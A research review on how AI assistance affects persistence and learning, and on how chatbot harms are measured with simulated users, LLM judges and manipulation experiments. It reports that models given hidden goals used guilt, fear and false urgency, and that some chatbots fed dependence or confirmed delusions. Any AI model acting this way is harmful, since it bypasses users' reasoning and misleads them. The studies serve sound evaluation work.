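An assistant that always gives correct answers could still discourage effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, which the researchers had given the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants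 could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

| Experiment | People | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. As a result, the final sample excluded 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, which screened everyone with an unaided pretest, the effect on solving fell from 0.45 to 0.20 s.d., and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment found significant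 effects on both, but it was the smallest experiment. Overall, there is fairly consistent evidence that people solve fewer problems straight after losing AI help, and weaker evidence that they give up sooner.

In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI access said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used the AI solved 89%. The non-users had no more help than the comparison group, which solved 77%, so their 12-point lead can't be an effect of using AI. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, although the three easy pretest questions had shown no significant difference between the groups.

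The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who requested AI help did worse once the help ended. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than with how often they had asked for help.

### Trials that found no loss

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result to the Turkish trial. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students could use any AI tool in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. Proctors watched them work, and the students then took a test without help. A week later, everyone took another test and wrote a new essay, again without AI.

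| Unaided outcome | Effect of earlier AI access (s.d.) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | +0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | +0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later | +0.24 | 0.083 |

The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The results a week later narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The same-day result is less reliable for another reason, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Excluding students who admitted doing so reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results don't have this problem, though they are less certain. The essay is especially useful because students had to argue from evidence in their own words, and the AI group improved most in its use of evidence.

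Most of these students had used AI mainly to explain things. Those who had it write for them produced far better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This group was only about seven people, or 9% of AI users. Six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes provide stronger evidence that the kind of use matters. The experiments randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. Steering them away from copying and towards explanation or effort raised later scores in four of the six.

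The fixed study time may also have helped. At home, a student can let the chatbot finish her assignment in ten minutes and spend the other 25 on something else. Contractor and Reyes deliberately ruled this out, so their trial measures how much students learn per hour of study with AI but not how long they would choose to study.

The largest of these trials, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to write an email to their boss diagnosing a business problem. A randomly chosen group had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among the more educated. Afterwards, without AI, everyone had to state the cause of the problem in their own words and answer questions about the material.

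People who had used the assistant did no worse on questions about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they kept a small part of their gain. This is good evidence that users had not just pasted in an answer they didn't understand. But nobody had to solve a new problem alone.

Two other trials that Fan reviews had very different results, probably because the AI did different jobs. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a difference of 0.74 s.d., and were not significantly faster. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy. Participants still had to respond themselves, while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and their skill improved by 0.98 s.d.

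Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot, but it shows that AI help does not always make people learn less.

### Brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much smaller study, attracted attention because it seemed to show the loss in the brain. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays over several months. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links between signals from different parts of the scalp, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people returned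 for a fourth session, in which some switched between ChatGPT and no help. Those who gave up ChatGPT did not fully recover, and the researchers warned of accumulating "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the study needed about 159 people. By the formula used earlier for experiments on feeds, a comparison of two groups of 18 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.93 s.d. or more. The study's researchers also ran up to 1,000 analyses of electrode pairs and did not make clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many comparisons produce. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had a larger number of significant links than the group without help. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contradicts itself about which group quoted better in the fourth session.

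People naturally find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, which is a simpler explanation for the quoting result than a weakened mind. Stanković and colleagues point out that search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people who had no help, which also counts against the idea that every kind of outside help builds up cognitive debt. The study is a reason to run a larger trial with a proper test of unaided writing, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT harms the brain.

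### Following wrong advice

Independent reasoning also includes noticing when an assistant is wrong, or admitting that one doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 3%.

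In another experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI slightly less and got more answers right. But those with AI still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for those without.

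This is strong evidence about what happens when an assistant is confidently wrong, but the experiments can't show how often that happens. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model, and the stronger models they checked got many of the answers right. The participants also couldn't find out that the AI was unreliable.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether feedback helps people judge how far to trust an assistant. People answered questions on physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time.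 Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record gave the assistant no advantage.

People can learn to distrust a bad assistant within five conversations if they find out when it is wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job or leave a partner may never learn whether its advice was wrong.

### Is it a loss to hand work to a tool?

Most people can't work out a square root by hand, but they manage well with a calculator. If a tool is cheap, reliable and always available, practising without it can be a waste of time. On this view, a drop in unaided scores after AI use matters no more than a drop in mental arithmetic after calculators arrived. Even following advice without checking it can be sensible.

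The research on wrong advice itself lends this some support. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without much scrutiny. In their experiments, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. A correct AI raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 15. If p is the share of questions the AI gets right, and people respond in the same way whatever p is, they gain on average when:

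25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.375

An assistant that was right only 40% of the time would therefore have made these people slightly more accurate overall, even though they were bad at catching its mistakes. Today's leading models are right far more often than that on most reasoning problems.

But the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. One fatal suggestion can outweigh 99 correct ones, and catching it takes knowledge of medicine. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly if it failed. Hamsa Bastani similarly said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that students need basic skills to use the tools well later. Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions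 will struggle with algebra, even if she never has to add fractions by hand as an adult.

Whether losing a skill matters depends on the skill and on who is responsible for the result. There is little reason to object when an adult lets software format her references. The case for keeping a skill is much stronger when the person must approve the AI's work or needs the skill to learn something harder.

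To test the supervision argument directly, researchers could train one group with AI and another without, wait a month, and then have both groups check AI-written work that contains planted errors. If the group trained with AI found as many errors as the other group, the calculator comparison would be much more convincing. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that none of the studies it reviews can substitute for a delayed test like this.

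### Feeling more capable

Many regular users would say that AI has made them more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, using video diaries and interviews of about two hours each at the participants' homes or workplaces. Most participants said they felt more able to shape their own lives. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, said that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to over 80%. She kept using her chatbot even after it repeatedly said it would make a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it.

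Some users also felt they were losing something. Travis was delighted with the help he got with data analysis, but he caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

These interviews are good evidence of why people keep using chatbots that make mistakes, but the team did not test anyone's abilities or compare the interviewees with people who didn't use AI. Rhonda may have become more capable, or only more confident. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may lead to weaker abilities later. They also deliberately recruited keen users, which left out people who had tried chatbots and given up.

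In studies that compared the two, people's impressions of how AI affected their learning or performance often differed from measured results. In the Turkish trial, students with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those with the tutor thought it had significantly improved their exam performance, but it had made little difference. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study of experienced programmers who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

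Their own students who had been allowed AI did better at this, guessing on average that it had raised their scores by 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had not been allowed it expected a gain of 25.5 points. An accurate average doesn't mean that each student knew how much AI had helped, but using AI seems to have corrected some inflated expectations. The argument for trials before release assumes that users cannot detect such effects themselves, which these results only partly support.

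### Temporary reliance and lasting loss

A low score just after AI help ends can have several causes. People may need a few minutes to get used to working alone again. They may have missed some practice, which they could make up later. Or they may have lost a skill they once had. The experiments by Liu and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes because they ended after three unaided problems.

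In a trial by Barcaui (2025) that Fan describes, 120 people studied with or without unrestricted use of a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. A few minutes of difficulty can't explain a difference measured after that long. The result shows that the chatbot users retained less of the new material, but it doesn't show that they lost an ability they already had.

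The evidence over longer periods is observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do for them, and that their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. Something else may have changed over those years, but a general decline in ability or effort would not explain the rise in unsupervised scores. The records don't show whether students forgot the material or never learned it.

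Researchers can detect the loss of a skill only in people who already have it. One widely cited study found that doctors performed colonoscopies without AI less well after they began using it than before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. A better trial would test experienced doctors without AI, randomly assign them to work with or without it for six months, and test them all again unaided. Both groups would then work without AI for a month before a final test. If the AI group had fallen behind but caught up during that month, its doctors' reliance on the software was temporary. If they were still behind, a month of ordinary practice had not restored the skill, and the hospital would need to find out whether retraining could.

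## Can simulated users and automated judges stand in for people?

A six-month trial with experienced doctors would be worth running, but a developer might replace the software before the trial ended. Human trials are also expensive, and some would be unethical, such as exposing depressed teenagers to a chatbot to find out whether it encourages self-harm. A program can simulate a depressed teenager thousands of times at no risk to anyone, and another program can score the conversations. A large language model that scores another model's behaviour is called an LLM judge.

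The scores are evidence about harm only if the judge assesses the conversations correctly and the behaviour it looks for affects people as the designers assume.

### From a worry to a pass rate

In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used ImpactBench to test how ten leading models treat their users. Suppose an expert worries that chatbots make choices people should make for themselves. The benchmark turns that worry into a score in five steps:

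1. **Metric.** The expert submits the concern with supporting evidence, or the team takes it from an existing benchmark. An LLM drafts a description of behaviour that would be visible in a transcript, such as inviting the user to weigh the options by her own priorities, and the team's experts revise it. The 809 metrics describe 460 desirable behaviours and 349 harmful ones.
2. **Scenario.** Another LLM writes three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. In the paper's example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course.
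3. **Simulated user.** Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner, with private instructions to make the tested model fail. It makes certain moves at set points, such as mentioning in its third message that enrolment is about to close. Otherwise it responds to what the model writes.
4. **Conversation.** The two exchange up to six messages each.
5. **Judge.** GPT-5.6 Luna reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred, without knowing whether the benchmark counts it as good or bad.

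Running six scenarios for each of 809 metrics on ten models produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
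| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in showing desirable behaviour, with scores for avoiding harm ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when pressed it supplied the whole essay, "ready to paste in".

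These percentages show how chatbots respond when simulated users try to make them misbehave, so they don't measure how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use. The team's experts reviewed a sample of the conversations and rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 70.9% of them. Some metrics may also be faulty. No model ever passed the seven harm metrics from one source, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules before blaming the models.

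The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It and the related GPT-5.6 Terra took the top two places on both measures. Their answers may have been the best, but a judge might also favour answers that resemble its own. Scoring the same transcripts with another company's model would help show whether this affected the results.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier benchmark that uses single messages instead of conversations. It uses 3,000 simulated queries, covering six behaviours, to test whether assistants support "human agency", a person's capacity to shape their own future. The researchers ran it on 25 models. An LLM judge starts each answer at ten points and deducts points for faults. For example, it deducts seven if the assistant gives the full solution to a student who asked only for guidance.

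Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at leaving users' values alone. Sturgeon and colleagues tested how models treat users' values by inventing users with odd priorities, such as a love of palindromes, who had to choose between that priority and something like money. A model lost points for steering them towards the money, even though some people would consider that good advice. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that such judgements are contestable and discourage using the scores to rank models. ImpactBench includes metrics adapted from this benchmark, so similar results from the two would not independently confirm each other.

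### How good is the judge?

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to review a sample of the ImpactBench conversations. The majority of experts agreed with the LLM judge in 83.3% of the cases compared. Some of that agreement could have come from luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

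If the experts and the judge each pass half of the conversations, they would agree on half of them by chance. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.667, the figure the team reports, which means the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement on chance.

The same 83.3% agreement could be barely better than chance in another sample. If both sides passed 90% of conversations, they would agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa would then be (0.833 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.07.

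The figure is based on little evidence. Only four of the 809 metrics had several experts rating the same conversations. At nine conversations per metric, that would be 36 conversations, so true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. On those four metrics, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and agreed least on whether a model had supported learning. The judge, run three times on the same 240 conversations, gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them.

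A method can also score high on agreement with people while ignoring details that matter. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether AI agents know when to ask permission before acting, for instance before deleting a file. It included a deliberately crude rule that looked for certain words, which agreed with human labels on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But when given 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail, such as whether the user could recover the deleted file, the rule gave different answers in only 9 pairs.

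Developers could check LLM judges in the same way, with pairs of transcripts that differ only in the behaviour in question. They should also test models on real tasks, because every model in Pochampally's study stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Even a perfect automated judge could determine only what happened in the transcript. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing one of their metrics does not show that users become more autonomous, healthier or better at learning.

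### Reading real conversations

Companies can avoid relying on unrealistic simulated users by having an LLM judge read what real users wrote. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

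| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user's family and the government are spying on them | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes every message to a love interest, and the user sends them unchanged | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

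The rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. A shy man who asks Claude to write his message to a woman may get exactly what he wanted to say, or words he later regrets. Sharma and colleagues counted harm only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user returning to write "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Their count misses people who regretted a message but never told Claude, and people who never realised Claude had misled them, so the researchers consider their figures a likely lower bound.

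The classifier's mistakes could instead inflate the figures. A rate of 0.048% is about 720 conversations in 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 4,000, false alarms would account for about half of those 720. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

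The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and in those where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only in conversations with signs of actual harm to users' actions or value judgements, which often included expressions of regret. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, since people who have accepted one may be grateful for it.

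### Does manipulative behaviour change minds?

Benchmarks and transcript studies both rely on the assumption that worse behaviour by a model means worse effects on people. The most direct test of this assumption is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

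Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported letting the police use live facial recognition. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups. One group talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with the same model, which also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

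Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. The researchers told them at the end that the group was fictitious.

An LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. If the frequency of these tactics predicted how often people changed their minds, those who talked to the model with manipulative instructions should have done so much more often than the others.

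| Topic | Compared with reading cards | Instructions to manipulate, compared with a hidden goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Investments | Both versions changed more opinions and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing opinions, with no significant difference in the other outcomes |
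| Health supplements | The manipulative version made more people switch sides; the other version strengthened fewer existing opinions | Made more people switch sides |

Manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict changed beliefs or choices. In the policy experiments, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies had no detectable extra effect, though the experiments could have missed a small one. If the three topics had similar numbers of participants, each group had about 1,100 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome. Each opinion measure used only part of a group, so it was less sensitive.

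People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These associations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The model instructed not to deceive probably succeeded largely through ordinary one-sided argument. A developer could therefore train a chatbot to stop using guilt and fear, and get a much better manipulation score, without changing its influence on users. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is still worth measuring because it wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even when it fails to change their minds. That is a good reason to penalise it, but developers can't use a manipulation score to estimate how many people a chatbot will influence.

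*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or benign. The researchers scored every transcript with automated methods from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's opinions moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

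Some of the movement was probably noise, since a person who answers 60 before a conversation and 66 after it may not have changed her mind. Such noise would weaken every correlation. But when the researchers asked LLMs to predict each person's final answer from the transcript and their first answer, the correlations with actual opinion change were 0.38 to 0.46. The transcripts therefore contained useful information that the manipulation scores did not capture.

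### When a substitute measure misleads

A surrogate measure is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Relying on one can go badly wrong, as it did in a well-known example from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Many doctors prescribed the drugs in the hope of saving lives.

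The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. It admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment was working by the surrogate measure. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The extra beats were a sign of danger, but a drug that removed them would not necessarily make patients safer. Similarly, dependent users may get more flattery from their chatbots even if the flattery did not make them dependent. A correlation between a behaviour and a harm is therefore not enough to justify using the behaviour as a surrogate. Researchers also need to know whether changing the behaviour changes the harm.

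To find out whether benchmark scores predict harm, developers could build perhaps ten versions of a chatbot with different scores, randomly assign people to use one of them for a month, and measure the harm directly. If the versions with better scores reliably did less harm, developers could use the benchmark alone for similar models, with an occasional trial to check that the relationship still held. The DeepMind experiments made one such comparison for manipulation, and the relationship did not appear in the experiments on policy.

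Some chatbot behaviours, such as giving a suicidal teenager instructions for self-harm, are failures whatever a trial might show about the average user. Simulated users are most valuable for finding such failures, because they can do so before a real teenager receives a harmful reply.

### Simulated populations for testing feeds

Testing a feed in simulation requires a whole population of simulated users who read, click, follow accounts and write posts. Such a population could in principle reveal effects that experiments on individuals miss, such as politicians learning to post more insults. Nitzberg and Groth's plan for trials modeled on drug trials relied on a simulated population.

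Simulated users can be fairly convincing in conversation but may still affect a chatbot differently than real people do. The ImpactBench team's experts rated 81.4% of a sample as somewhat or very realistic. But when Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the judge found manipulative tactics in a larger share of the model's replies, which they attribute to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how often the model manipulates real ones.

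Predicting how people will change is harder still. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, opinion changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points on the 100-point scale, so guessing the average change for everybody would typically be wrong by about 22 points. The LLMs' typical errors ranged from 20 points for the best to 21.9 for the worst, even though they were given what the real person had typed, which a simulation would not have. Researchers often build simulated users from profiles of age, background and personality scores, but adding this information did not consistently improve the predictions.

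A feed test needs the average difference between two groups, which is easier to predict than one person's reaction. The LLMs' average errors in Shen's study were between 0.1 and 2.8 points. For comparison, removing most hostile posts from people's X feeds changed their warmth towards the other party by only 2.1 points. If a simulation made the same error in both groups, the error would cancel out of the comparison, but the errors may differ. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models tested, overestimated opinion change most when the chatbot had a harmful aim, so it could make a harmful design look worse than it was.

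Developers could check a simulated population against experiments already run on real people. For example, when researchers experimented on X, switching the algorithm on shifted some users' political opinions, but switching it off did not shift them back. Simulated users should respond the same way. An LLM may have seen these results in training, so the fairest check would use experiments published after its training ended.

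Passing such checks would support using the simulation for similar changes to similar feeds. It would provide little evidence that the simulation can predict how politicians and newspapers adapt to a new ranking, because hardly any experiments have measured those effects.

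## Do results from a short trial hold once the system adapts?

A trial on real people avoids the weaknesses of simulated ones, but a recommender keeps learning from its users during and after the trial. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign urging people to stop watching and go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that users watched more late at night instead.

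Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly reminders, most of them under thirty seconds long. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers then compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 from the other 90%. Only 18.5% of the sample with the bonus received a reminder, because the bonus didn't guarantee a place in the feed and had no effect on people who were asleep. In the sample without the bonus, 2.3% received one.

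During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and overall use was 2.18% higher. The researchers followed both groups for another eight weeks. These figures use weekly totals, so the first row differs slightly from the daily averages:

| Period | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| One week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Four weeks later | +4.9% | +0.9% |
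| Eight weeks later | +3.6% | No significant difference |

The lasting rise in late-night use is well established, but the evidence for a lasting rise in overall use is weaker because the increase was not statistically significant at the 5% level in several weeks.

### How a reminder could retrain the feed

Luo and colleagues propose this explanation:

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimates a user's interest in celebrities and shows her few videos of them. She can't watch what she doesn't see, so her records give the system no reason to change.
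2. The bonus puts a celebrity's reminder in her feed, and she watches it.
3. Her response becomes training data.
4. The updated system shows her more entertainment of that sort. The bonus has ended by then, but she likes the new feed better and stays longer.

The platform's logs provide some support for this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group and anime's was 2.5% higher, while cars, books and current affairs had lower shares. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment generally gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, stayed the same, so the campaign probably hadn't just made people like the app more.

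People became more likely to watch the videos the feed offered them in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the celebrities had also worked as advertisements for themselves, the increase should have been larger for celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues take the broad increase as a sign of better matching, though they accept that they can't rule out advertising entirely.

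Other details fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than that of games, which is odd if the system had learned that users liked celebrities. The theory also predicts the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. For people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, the implied increase in late-night use was 93%, a large effect for one short video.

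Habit is another plausible cause, since people who stayed up during the campaign may have got used to it. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so later viewing could by itself bring more games and anime into their feeds. Comparing only the two groups' daytime feeds would help test this. A more direct test would keep the responses of a random half of the treated users out of the training data. If late-night use returned to normal in that half alone, retraining would be the cause.

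Whatever caused the backfire, a test that stopped after one week would have detected it but missed that it persisted. The platform could have cancelled the campaign and assumed the problem was over. If ordinary late-night use stayed roughly level, about three-quarters of the extra viewing came after the campaign ended. On X, the accounts people had followed seemed to prolong the algorithm's influence. Users can unfollow accounts, but they can't inspect or undo what a platform's model has learned about them.

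### Users in different groups affect one another

The treatment in the sleep experiment may have somewhat affected the comparison group too, because the platform trains its system on everyone's behaviour. If so, the measured effects are smaller than the true effects.

Suppose a company runs a test in which half of its users get a ranking that gives new videos more exposure. Their viewing shows which new videos are good. Because both rankings train on the same data, the old ranking then recommends those videos to everyone else. This makes the old ranking look better than it would on its own, so the test understates the difference. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) found signs of this on a large recommender, in a test of such a change that assigned whole countries to one ranking or the other. Among countries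 that kept the old ranking, viewing of new videos was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in countries that got the new ranking. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't regard it as fully rigorous evidence.

People also affect each other directly. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes the effect of one teenager quitting social media from the effect of all her schoolmates quitting too. In an invented example, a girl's well-being rises by 2 points when she stops comparing herself with people online, but falls by 3 when her friends make plans without her. She ends up 1 point worse off if she quits alone, but 2 points better off if the whole school quits, because nobody is left out. An ordinary trial, which assigns individuals, would find that quitting does harm, and a school considering a ban would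 wrongly conclude that the ban would harm its students.

### Creators learn what the ranking rewards

Small trials also miss changes in what people post. Suppose a cookery app tests a ranking that favours arguments on 1% of its users for two weeks. The trial is too small and short for cooks to notice that arguments now attract more viewers. After a full release, they see that insulting other people's recipes brings in viewers, and within six months the app is full of insults.

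Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this is how algorithms can seriously damage the supply of information even when results on short-term persuasion are weak or mixed. The argument is sound, but the evidence on the size of the effect is mixed.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski describes an experiment that used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from ordinary users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users who saw less toxic content also wrote posts that were less toxic. A ranking that spreads hostility could therefore lead users to write more hostile posts, even if they aren't trying to attract an audience.

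Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, found little sign that politicians choose their subjects to attract engagement. The study covered more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 US elections. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than tweets on the economy or health care. But candidates mostly stuck to the subjects that voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This is good evidence against the idea that politicians simply post whatever gets the most engagement. However, it covers only their choice of subject, not their tone, which can be insulting on any subject.

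### Novelty wears off, and some effects grow

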